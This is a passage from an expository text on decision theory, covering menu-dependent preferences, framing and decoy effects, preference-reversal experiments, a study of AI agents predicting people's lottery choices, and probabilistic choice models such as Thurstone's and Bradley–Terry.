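The first two rows differ only in who chooses. Ben would be glad if the host handed him the mango, but he won't reach for it himself. In a similar example of Sen's, a guest would be delighted if the host offered him the most comfortable chair but is reluctant to head for it.

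The last two rows differ only in the menu, and Ben's choices in them violate α. He would take either mango from the larger tray, so α requires that he still take one when the other is gone. His choices also violate WARP, because he takes a mango over the apples from the larger tray but an apple over the same mango from the smaller one. They do not violate β, since he would take either apple from the smaller tray and neither from the larger one.

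Sen calls preferences menu-independent if one overall ranking gives the ranking for any menu once the missing alternatives are deleted. Ben's preferences as chooser are not menu-independent, because no single ranking puts a mango both above and below the same apple.

Sen's theorems connect this property to choice. Suppose Ana has menu-independent preferences and chooses whatever ranks at least as high as everything else on the menu. She then chooses A from a menu exactly when she would choose it from each pair of A and another item on that menu. Such choices are called binary, and they always satisfy α, because a smaller menu only removes pairs from which A has to be chosen. Conversely, if someone's choices from all menus are binary, some menu-independent relation produces them. If that relation is a weak ordering, the choices also satisfy WARP.

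Choices can be binary even if preferences vary with the menu. Ana might rank juice above coffee when tea is available and coffee above juice when it is not. As long as she takes tea whenever it is available, her choices will not show the change.

Sen's notation can represent any choices, since each menu can have its own ranking with the chosen alternative on top. To explain choices, a theory has to restrict how the rankings vary from menu to menu.

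### Menus that give reasons and frames that do not

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) distinguishes two ways a menu can affect a person's reasons. One is by providing information. In an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, a restaurant customer prefers fish to steak until he learns that frog's legs are also available. He then orders steak, because a restaurant that serves them probably cooks steak well.

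The menu can also affect whether an alternative meets a standard the person cares about, as with Ben's manners. Luce and Raiffa also describe an arbitrator who considers how far each party falls short of the best result available to them. Suppose she divides £100 equally between two people. If a new rule caps the first person's share at £50, an equal split gives him the most he could get, while the second person still falls £50 short. To share the disappointment more evenly, the arbitrator may now give the first person £40 and the second £60, although the equal split is still available.

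A frame affects choice without giving the person a reason to choose differently. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write a choice problem as *(A, f)*, where *A* is the set of alternatives and *f* is the frame. Their examples of frames include the order of names on a ballot and a picture of a casino table on a holiday catalogue. Laboratory experiments have produced many framing effects, as well as decoy effects, in which adding an alternative changes how people choose between two others.

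Not every circumstance outside the menu is a frame. A matchmaker who chooses different husbands for different women is not subject to a framing effect, because each couple is a different outcome. A default pension plan is a frame if employees never get round to changing it, but it is information if they take it as their employer's advice. The same choices can fit either description, so choices alone may not show whether something is a frame.

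### One relation behind many frames

Salant and Rubinstein's choice function takes a menu A and a frame f, and c(A, f) is the alternative the person chooses. An observer who cannot see the frames knows only which alternatives the person sometimes chooses from each menu. Salant and Rubinstein ask whether these are exactly the maximal alternatives under one underlying relation.

Only one strict relation could do this. It ranks x above y when the person chooses x from the pair {x, y} in every frame. Salant and Rubinstein prove that it works, and is transitive, if two conditions hold:

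- **Salient consideration:** each frame brings one ordering to mind, and the person takes the alternative that ranks highest in it.
- **Extended γ:** if the person chooses x from menu A in some frame and from menu B in some frame, there is a frame in which they choose x from A and B combined.

In one example, a person assigns utilities of 1 to juice, 2 to coffee and 3 to tea, and adds 1.5 to whichever drink is the default. If coffee is the default, it scores 3.5 and beats tea. If juice is the default, it scores 2.5, which beats coffee but not tea. Tea beats juice in every frame, while the order of the other two pairs depends on the default, so the underlying relation ranks tea above juice and leaves the other pairs unranked. This relation is one of Luce's semiorders, with the default's bonus of 1.5 as the threshold.

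A stronger condition makes the relation complete as well as transitive. If the person chooses x from menu A in some frame and y from menu B in some frame, and y is also in A, then there must be a frame in which they choose x from the combined menu. The default example fails this condition. Depending on the default, the person may choose juice over coffee and coffee over tea, but no default makes them choose juice from all three.

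Sometimes no preference relation fits a person's choices. Suppose someone ranks three films and watches her favourite of those available when she is in a good mood and her least favourite when she is in a bad one. She sometimes chooses the middle film over each of the others, so a relation that fit her choices could not rank either of them above it. Yet she never chooses it when all three are available, which violates extended γ.

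Even when a relation fits, it can leave out most of what matters. Suppose a consumer multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements for it and chooses the product with the highest result. With enough advertising any product can be chosen, so the relation ranks no product above another, although the consumer has definite values. Another person considers only the first few alternatives that catch her attention and takes the one she likes best. The relation ranks A above B if she both notices A sooner and likes it more. If we swapped her order of attention with her order of preference, the relation would stay the same, so we can't tell from it which order is her preference.

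Ties can also mislead. A shopper who takes the first satisfactory item on a list will appear indifferent among all the satisfactory items, but he may value some much more than others, and anyone who wants to help him should list those first. Some economists read the underlying relation as a ranking of what is good for the person. Salant and Rubinstein's examples justify their reservations about this reading.

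### Labels in a population

Firms often know each product's share of sales but not who bought what. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, ask whether consumers who each maximise a frame-dependent utility could produce such shares. In their model the menu is fixed, and a seller frames some of the products, for instance with a "best-seller" label. A product x has utility u(x) without a label and u(x) + v(x) with one, where v(x) is never negative, so a label can raise the utility of its own product but doesn't affect the others.

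For a single consumer, this model is equivalent to the condition that removing labels from products she did not choose never changes her choice. For a population, the model is a random utility model in which the shares come from a mixture of such consumers. It rules out some combinations of shares that look plausible. For example, if product a never has a label, the model does not allow its share to be 70% when its rivals b and c have no labels, 45% when either one alone has a label, and 10% when both do.

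Labelling b alone lowers a's share by 25 percentage points, from 70% to 45%, and so does labelling c alone. A consumer who abandons a when both are labelled must prefer labelled b or labelled c to a, so she would also have abandoned a if only that one had been labelled. Labelling both can therefore lower a's share by at most 50 points, to 20%, so a share of 10% is impossible.

Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that a set of inequalities of this kind, covering products with and without labels, holds exactly when some mixture of these consumers could produce the data. Shoppers could violate the inequalities and still maximise utility. For example, two labels together might make them suspicious of the only product without one, an effect the model excludes. The shares also don't generally reveal the mixture of consumers. With three products, a consumer in the model could have any of 33 patterns of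 choice, compared with six in the standard random utility model.

### Reference points

People often judge alternatives against a reference point, such as what they already have. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) uses "reference point" for any factor, other than the two alternatives themselves, that their ranking depends on, and this factor can be the rest of the menu.

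Lim (2020), in *Essays in Decision Theory*, treats the reference point as a context parameter set by the menu. A person has a fixed ranking of alternatives by how likely they are to stand out. The highest-ranked available alternative becomes the reference point and determines which utility function the person maximises. When the alternatives are lotteries, the reference point is the safest available lottery, and a safer reference point makes the person more risk-averse.

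Expected utility maximisation can explain the Allais choices if the utility function depends on the menu. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the dollar amount when a sure $2,400 is on the menu, and the dollar amount itself when L₄ is the safest lottery. From the first menu she chooses L₂, which has an expected utility of 48.99, against 48.83 for L₁. From the second she chooses L₃, which has an expected utility of 825, against 816 for L₄.

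To keep the theory from fitting every pattern of choice, Lim requires every menu to contain a reference alternative for which choices satisfy WARP across all the smaller menus that include it. Ben's choices fail this test because, whichever fruit on the larger tray we pick as the reference, we can remove a different fruit, a mango, and he will switch to an apple. Lim's theory therefore covers a sure payment that makes people cautious, but not a rule against taking the last fruit.

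A theory can include a reference point and still rank lotteries the same way in every menu. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) uses one complete, transitive and continuous ranking of all lotteries. It weakens independence rather than these properties, and adds axioms for how the reference point forms. The reference point in this theory can explain unusual attitudes to risk, but not a change in the ranking of the same two lotteries between menus.

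### Redescribing the alternatives

The standard way to keep a single ordering is to say that the mango on the smaller tray is a different alternative, "the last mango". Ben's choices then fit the ranking

a mango with another left ≻ an apple with another left ≻ the last mango.

To cover the case in which the host chooses, we also have to distinguish taking the last mango from receiving it.

Hausman's axiom of context independence requires that alternatives be described to include the features of the context that affect preference. Someone may prefer bread to cereal when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there is none. If bread with butter available counts as a different alternative from bread without it, her preferences do not change with the context.

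The philosopher John Broome defends redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991), arguing that without it we would condemn reasonable people as inconsistent. His example is Maurice, who chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would then be cowardly. These choices form a cycle only if staying at home is the same outcome in both cases, and staying at home after refusing a mountaineering trip is a different outcome from staying at home instead of seeing Rome.

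Sen objects that if we may redescribe the alternatives whenever choices look inconsistent, the consistency conditions no longer rule anything out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show this in the extreme case, where the whole menu is part of each alternative. Ben then chooses "a mango from a tray of one mango and two apples" or "a mango from a tray of two mangoes and two apples". Each alternative appears on only one menu, so no two choices can conflict, and even someone who chose at random would satisfy every condition.

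They avoid this by specifying, for each alternative, which menus leave it unchanged in the respects that matter to the person. If every menu does, the result is the standard theory. If each menu makes it a different alternative, the theory is empty. Between these extremes, the theory makes predictions. For example, if Ben cares only about which fruit he gets and whether it is the last of its kind, he should still refuse a single mango on a tray with five apples. If he takes it, he has violated α even under the new description.

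Broome limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last mango and taking one of two are different alternatives because politeness can justify a preference between them. But nobody has reason to prefer meat labelled "75% lean" to the same meat labelled "25% fat", so a shopper who switches between the meat and a rival product when the label changes cannot claim that the label makes it a different good. Broome's limit therefore allows redescription when the menu gives a reason to prefer one alternative, but not when only the frame changes. Gustafsson relies on the same principle in his reply to people who redescribe outcomes to escape money pumps.

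With this limit, consistency depends on judging which preferences are rational, something many economists hoped to avoid. The limit also suits evaluation better than prediction. If a diner superstitiously refuses the third item on any menu, an economist who wants to predict his order must include each item's position in its description, even if the superstition is irrational. Prediction depends on what the person actually cares about, as in the approach of Bhattacharyya and colleagues.

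Redescription also creates preferences that are hard to observe. A mango cannot be both the last one and one of two on the same tray, so Ben never chooses between "the last mango" and "a mango with another left". We infer his ranking of these two by comparing each with an apple, but this method assumes that his preferences are transitive, so we cannot use it to test whether they are.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that redescription supports Sen's broader claim that nobody can judge whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing that person's aims. An economist has to know that Ben cares about manners before choosing the description that makes his choices consistent. Their conclusion seems right, and Broome's limit does not remove the problem, since it also relies on information beyond the choices. An observer can say only that someone's choices are inconsistent if the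 descriptions include everything that matters to that person.

### Several orderings

Another approach keeps the original alternatives and allows several orderings. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) explain a person's choices with a set of orderings. The item chosen from each menu must rank highest among that menu's items in at least one ordering. The fewer orderings this takes, the better the explanation. Explaining the choices of Luce and Raiffa's customer takes two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

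With N alternatives, N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain the choices of someone who chooses one item from every menu. The proof starts with any alternative b that the person does not choose from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 alternatives gets an ordering that puts it first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b, the ordering with that item first explains the choice. If they choose b, the menu must be missing at least one alternative, and b is the best available item in the ordering that puts a missing alternative first.

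As the number of alternatives, N, grows, the proportion of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 orderings shrinks towards zero. Explaining choices among many alternatives with only two orderings is therefore an achievement. With three alternatives, however, two orderings can explain any choices at all, including Ana's switch to juice when the café runs out of coffee. The explanation of the restaurant customer's choices is convincing because we know when each ordering applies and why, as Kalai and colleagues partly acknowledge.

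The number of orderings can also be a poor guide to how simple a person's rule is. If there are N options, explaining the choices of a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake requires log₂ N orderings, rounded up, or ten for 1,024 slices. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale requires more than N − 6√N, or over 9,400 for 10,000 candidates, although the rule fits in one sentence. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such a voter may be balancing two opposed considerations on every menu, which their method cannot represent because it applies only one ordering to each menu.

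### Properties that matter in context

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, offer a fuller account of why rankings change. They assume that a person sees each alternative as a bundle of properties and has one fixed ranking of bundles. The context determines which properties the person cares about.

In their example, a guest cares about the size of a fruit and about not taking the last of its kind. Offered two small apples and a big banana, she takes an apple, because she ranks "small and polite" above "big". A second guest has the same ranking of bundles and also takes an apple. But if someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell of chocolate makes him stop caring about politeness, and he takes the banana.

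The first guest always cares about the same properties, though one of them depends on the menu. Dietrich and List call this context-relatedness. They use the term context-variance for the second guest, who cares about different properties in different contexts. They suggest that following norms often involves context-relatedness and that framing effects often involve context-variance. A modeller could account for the first guest's choices by redescribing the fruit as "polite" or "impolite", but doing the same for the second guest would require knowing in advance when he stops noticing politeness.

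The account has two safeguards against fitting every possible set of choices. If a person cares about different properties in two contexts, the contexts themselves must differ, for example in whether chocolate is present. The modeller must also list in advance the properties that might matter. Dietrich and List prove that, given such a list, the account can explain a person's choices if and only if the person treats alternatives with the same listed properties alike and their choices are consistent when we describe the alternatives as bundles of those properties. But if the list includes properties such as "being this mango on this tray", the account can explain any choices, just as redescription can when it makes the whole menu part of each alternative.

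Even a short list may leave several explanations for a choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who chooses coffee over peppermint tea because she prefers the taste. If the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, the theory that she cares only about the cup's colour predicts the same choice. Swapping the cups would show which explanation is right. If nobody ever swaps them, her choices cannot show this, but Dietrich and List also accept other evidence, such as what she says when asked.

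## What psychological experiments show about stable preferences

When a person's choices have several possible explanations, an observer can ask her what she prefers, but her answers help only if they express the same ranking as her choices. Psychologists test this by measuring one preference in two ways. If Ana ranks one gamble above another, she should choose it over the other and ask a higher price to sell it. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman call this requirement procedure invariance in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (2006, first published in 1990), and people often violate it in a predictable direction.

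### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of gambles with about the same expected value. One gamble in each pair, the P bet, had a high probability of winning. The other, the $ bet, had a large prize. This was the first pair:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Expected value |
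|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

Their earlier work suggested that people attend mostly to the chances when choosing between bets, and mostly to the amounts of money when pricing them. They therefore expected many people to choose the P bet but price the $ bet higher.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose the gamble they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each gamble and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. No money changed hands. Across six pairs, the answers divided as follows:

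| | Higher price for the P bet | Higher price for the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the P bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the $ bet. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) did this every time they had chosen the P bet.

Careless answers cannot explain the result. Suppose each student has one true ranking of each pair but sometimes misreports it, with an error rate of r in choosing and s in pricing, and let p be the share of cases in which the true preference is for the P bet. The share of cases in which choice and price agree, minus the share in which they disagree, should equal (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s). In the table this is 0.544 − 0.456 = 0.088. The product of the two agreeing cells, minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, should equal p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s). In the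 table this is about 0.026. Dividing the second figure by the first gives p(1 − p) ≈ 0.29, but p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no value of p fits. The closest is p = 0.5, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but the table shows rates of 42.5% and 3.1%.

The students were not indifferent either. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and when they chose the P bet, the average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they did not.

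The reversals seem to come from overpricing of the $ bets. Selling prices for these bets averaged $3.56 above expected value, while those for the P bets averaged 7 cents below it. Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people pricing an attractive gamble start from the prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, whereas a 33% chance of $16 needs a lot. When another group instead stated the most they would pay for each gamble, the overpricing disappeared and reversals became less common. Even so, 46 of 66 students made the predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one.

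In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money. Each student priced a gamble by naming the lowest sum he would accept for it, and a roulette wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold at the offer, and otherwise he played the gamble. He did best by naming his true price, because a higher one could make him miss an offer he would have liked and a lower one could make him sell for less than the gamble was worth to him. He answered each question three times, with a reminder of his earlier answers before the last. Six students still reversed whenever they had chosen the P bet, and five more did so some of the time.

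Such students are vulnerable to a money pump, like the stamp collector with cyclic preferences. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student had chosen the P bet all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the P bet and 550 for the $ bet. An experimenter could sell him the $ bet for 550 points, swap it for the P bet, which he prefers, and then buy the P bet from him for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points. Of the 11 students who discussed their reversals with the experimenter, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

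Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played with their own money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report the same preference reversals, even for gambles with a negative expected value.

### Attempts to explain the reversals away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote in the abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had set out to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics. They listed possible explanations, including weak incentives, indifference, bargaining habits that the phrase "selling price" might trigger, and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists. They then paid people according to their answers, let them report ties, and in some sessions asked for a cash equivalent without mentioning a sale. The reversals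 persisted under all these conditions, as Collins and James (2015) confirm in their review of the experiments. Real money seemed to make reversals more common, although that comparison depends on how one counts them.

Grether and Plott wrote that, at face value, the data suggest people are not optimising anything, even in the simplest choices. Other economists found a milder explanation. The roulette procedure reveals a person's true price only if her preferences satisfy the independence axiom, so someone whose ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive but violates independence, as the Allais choices do, might appear to reverse her preferences.

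Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this by paying people in a way that made only the order of their prices matter. Reversals were still common. They also added a sure sum of money to each pair of gambles, which let them separate cyclic choices from faulty prices. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the $ bet at $6 and the P bet at $3.80. By her prices, the $ bet is worth more than $5 for certain, and the P bet is worth less. The experimenter can check both by asking her to choose:

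| $ bet or $5? | P bet or $5? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ bet | $5 | her choices form a cycle | 10% |
| $5 | $5 | she priced the $ bet too high | 66% |
| $ bet | P bet | she priced the P bet too low | 6% |
| $5 | P bet | she did both | 18% |

In nine cases out of ten, her choices are transitive but her prices disagree with them. This failure differs from the cycles Tversky produced in 1969, which arose within a single task. The result also rules out the most pessimistic reading of Grether and Plott's data, since most people's choices among the three options did fit an ordering. But her prices are "too high" only compared with her choices. The experiment shows that pricing and choosing give different rankings, but it cannot show that choosing gives the right one.

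### Decoys

A second group of experiments keeps the task the same and changes the menu. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, beers, restaurants and other products. One menu described cars by fuel economy and by ride quality, on a scale where 60 meant "like a Jeep" and 100 "like a Rolls":

| Car | Ride quality | Miles per gallon |
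|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 | 27 |
| Competitor | 80 | 33 |
| Decoy | 100 | 24 |

The decoy has worse fuel economy than the target and no better ride, so nobody has a reason to choose it over the target. It does have a better ride than the competitor. The share of students who chose the target over the competitor rose from 44% without the decoy to 66% with it.

No collection of fixed rankings could produce this change. By property α, anyone who chooses the target from all three cars must also choose it from the first two, so adding a third car cannot bring the target new buyers. Psychologists call this condition regularity, and it had held up well in earlier experiments. Differences between groups of students could account for part of a single result, but the target's share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons, by about nine percentage points on average. The effect was weaker among the 93 students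 who chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoys and 53% without them, perhaps because many of these students repeated their earlier choices.

Huber and colleagues suggest several mechanisms. A car that does 24 miles per gallon may make the gap between 27 and 33 seem smaller. Alternatively, a student in a hurry may notice that the target is easy to compare with the decoy and choose the better of the two.

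The effect became a standard example in marketing courses, but most of the experiments described products by little more than pairs of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies to see whether it occurs with more realistic products. In one, people chose between a television at $350 and a better one at $503. The decoy cost $339 and had a much worse picture than the $350 set. When picture quality was given as a rating out of ten, adding the decoy raised the $350 television's share from 33% to 57%. When photographs showed the picture quality instead, adding the decoy lowered that share from 53% to 35%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger version with about 4,000 people again produced the effect with ratings but not with photographs.

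Frederick and colleagues found a significant effect in four of the five studies that used only numbers, and in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or descriptions. They found it in none of the 27 studies in which people could see, touch or taste at least one of the qualities that mattered. In one of these, adding a diluted grape drink seemed to make people less keen on the full-strength version. They also failed to reproduce a well-known classroom result about magazine subscriptions, using samples of 515 and 2,003 people, compared with 59 in the original.

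Recent studies mostly find that the attraction effect is real when options are described with numbers but unreliable when they are not. Its strength also varies with the order in which the options appear. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* distinguishes visible qualities that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from those they do not, such as its colour. This distinction may explain why some visual experiments find the effect and others do not. Ibarra and Suri (2025), in *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, gave 50 people 400 trials each of a rectangle task in which macaques had shown the effect, and found no reliable effect in humans. However, that task has correct answers, so it tests perception more than preference. Marini and Paglieri (2025), in *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces*, found that the effect persists on larger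 menus and is stronger with two decoys than with one, but weakens when more are added.

Decoy effects therefore count against a fixed ranking mainly when people have to trade off one numerical attribute against another. Preference reversals are stronger evidence because they persisted when experiments used real money and experienced gamblers, and despite a determined effort to eliminate them.

### Lives saved and lives lost

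Framing experiments change only the description of the options, while the task and the menu stay the same. In the best-known one, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first, although saving 200 out of 600 people and losing 400 seem to be the same outcome.

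In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

The interpretation of the framing effect is less secure. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean at least 200. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect vanished when the descriptions used "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". If people read the original sentences as minimums, the two groups were choosing between different options, and one ranking could explain both sets of choices.

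Frederick and colleagues also compared two ways of showing people the odds of a gamble. On menus without a decoy, 14% of people chose a risky gamble over a safer one when they saw the odds as percentages, and 24% did when they saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. In a second study the figures were 21% and 34%. Again, the two displays differ in more than framing, because people can only estimate a probability from a wheel.

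### Constructed or discovered

Paul Slovic, and separately John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, concluded from such experiments that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. The claim has three premises:

1. Features of a task that give a person no reason to change her ranking, such as whether she chooses or sets a price, often change which alternative comes out on top.
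2. These changes have a consistent direction, so they are not random errors in reporting a ranking she already has.
3. People use different methods in different tasks, and the methods predict the changes.

The conclusion is that, in such cases, she had no prior ranking of these alternatives and formed one using whatever method the task prompted.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, which used 49 pairs of gambles, gives good support to the third premise. Students chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the $ bet carried the smaller one. The losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes affected prices but had almost no correlation with choices (−0.03). Some students also said they had looked at different things in the two tasks.

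The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker. Pricing could be a biased measure of a stable ranking, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is a biased measure of a real weight. Much also stayed fixed in the experiments, since the students all wanted more money and better odds. They seem to have lacked a settled rate for trading one against the other, which the task supplied. The claim that people construct preferences is convincing if it is limited to this rate.

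In 1996 Plott proposed a rival account, the discovered preference hypothesis. On his view, people have stable preferences but need practice to find out how to act on them. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task may be impulsive and inconsistent, but with incentives, repetition and feedback, their choices come to reflect what they want. If he is right, preference reversals in the laboratory are mistakes due to inexperience, and economists can still assume an ordering wherever people have had time to learn.

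The best evidence for Plott's view comes from markets. Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), had people trade gambles in repeated auctions and told them the results. Preference reversals appeared in the first round. After five rounds, the prices people stated generally agreed with their choices, and the predicted reversals were no longer more common than the opposite kind.

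Consistency after practice is not enough to support Plott, because both accounts can explain it. Someone who hears the market price after every round may move her own price towards it without learning anything about what she wants. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported this kind of drift in auctions in 2003. A better test is whether people who start from different places end up with the same values, as they should if they are discovering preferences they already had.

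Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec ran a test of this kind, also published in 2003. They played people an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Those asked about 50 cents later demanded more money for listening, and the difference persisted over repeated rounds, though by then everyone knew what the noise was like. Within each group, people asked for more money to hear longer noises. They had a stable ranking of the noises by length, but how much money they wanted for a given noise depended on an arbitrary first question. Plott's hypothesis may hold for goods that people buy often and whose results they can judge, but practice with this noise made people consistent without bringing them to a common value.

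### Telling an AI agent what to choose

Now that people let AI agents choose for them, the difference between asking people what they prefer and watching what they choose matters in practice. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two as ways of instructing an agent. The 267 American participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. With those choices still in view, they then described their preferences in written instructions to an agent that would choose for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Their bonus could depend on their own choices or on an agent's, which gave them a financial reason to choose sincerely and write clearly.

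For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One received the 13 earlier choices and the other the written instructions. They measured how often each agent predicted the person's new choices:

| What the agent received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
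| A description that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

The difference between instructions and choices was small but statistically significant. As few as two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder questions. A standard expected utility model fitted to the 13 choices reached 75%, about the same as the agent that saw them.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of putting preferences into words, since a description Claude wrote from the same choices did nearly as well as the choices themselves. But when they repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its descriptions did no better than people's own. The gap was widest for people whose first 13 choices showed the most Allais-type patterns. Each additional pattern lowered the accuracy of the agent with instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of the agent with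 choices by 2.6. Among people with no such patterns, the two agents did about equally well.

The comparison also favours past choices because it tested the agents on new choices, and the reversal experiments suggest that one set of choices should predict another better than it predicts prices or descriptions. If the participants had priced the lotteries at the end instead, their past choices might have predicted their answers less well. Even the better agent wrongly predicted about a quarter of the new choices. Some of those errors may be the agent's mistakes, but others may have occurred because people had no settled ranking of the lotteries.

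People were also poor judges of which method suited them. An agent given their choices was more accurate for 46% of participants, one given their written instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Asked which agent should act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Giving an agent both kinds of information does not remove the problem, because it must still choose which to follow when they conflict. When they did, an agent running on Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and one running on GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

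## Preference as a probability of choosing

People who face the same choice twice, with the same menu and frame, often choose differently the second time, whether the two occasions are days or minutes apart (Strzalecki, *Stochastic Choice Theory*, 2025). What they want, know or notice may have changed in between. An experimenter who repeats a question many times therefore gets a frequency instead of a single answer. Let P(A, B) be the probability that an evaluator chooses A when the menu contains only A and B. Psychologists and economists have built theories of preference on these probabilities, and AI developers use one of these theories to fit reward models to human comparisons.

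### Two noisy impressions

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the first such theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In his theory, someone who compares two samples of handwriting forms an impression of how good each one is. Impressions of the same sample vary from one occasion to the next, and their average is the sample's score. Let s(A) and s(B) be the scores of two samples, σ(A) and σ(B) the standard deviations of their impressions, and r the correlation between the impressions of A and those of B.

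The observer chooses A when the impression of A is the higher of the two. The difference between the impressions has an average of s(A) − s(B) and a standard deviation of

d = √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B)).

If the impressions follow a normal curve, then

P(A, B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / d),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. In the simplest version, all impressions vary equally and independently. With their standard deviation as the unit, d is √2, so an observer who chooses A 76% of the time puts it one unit above B.

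The noise can differ between items, so equal choice frequencies do not imply equal distances. Thurstone gave an example equivalent to this one in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Samples A, B and C have scores of 0, 2 and 5, and their impressions have standard deviations of 2, 3 and 4.5. Observers choose B over A 71% of the time and C over B equally often, although the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B.

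The correlation r can be positive, as when an observer in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, or negative, as when a very fine sample makes its neighbour look worse. Thurstone had to assume that r was the same for every pair, since otherwise each new pair would add another unknown. Even with this assumption, an experimenter needs at least five samples, which give ten frequencies for estimating nine unknowns.

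### Bradley–Terry scores and Luce's axiom

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952. Each alternative has one score, and

P(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 8 and 7 give the same result, because only the gap matters:

| Gap between the scores | Probability of choosing the higher-scoring alternative | Odds |
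|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 |

Adding two gaps multiplies the corresponding odds. If Ana chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time and coffee over juice 73% of the time, the model predicts that she will choose tea over juice 88% of the time. With suitable units, the predictions of Thurstone's simplest version always differ from these by less than one percentage point, so experimenters would need a great many choices to tell the two models apart.

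In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an assumption about menus. His choice axiom states that the odds of choosing A rather than B are the same on every menu that contains both. If a café offers tea, coffee and juice, and Ana chooses tea 50% of the time, coffee 25% and juice 25%, the odds of tea against coffee are 2 to 1. They must stay at 2 to 1 when the café runs out of juice, so she then chooses tea two-thirds of the time. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.

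The axiom leads directly to a numerical scale, provided that no alternative has zero probability. Let v(X) be the probability of choosing X from the full set of alternatives. On a smaller menu S, the probabilities must keep the same proportions and add up to 1, so

P(A from S) = v(A) / Σ v(X),

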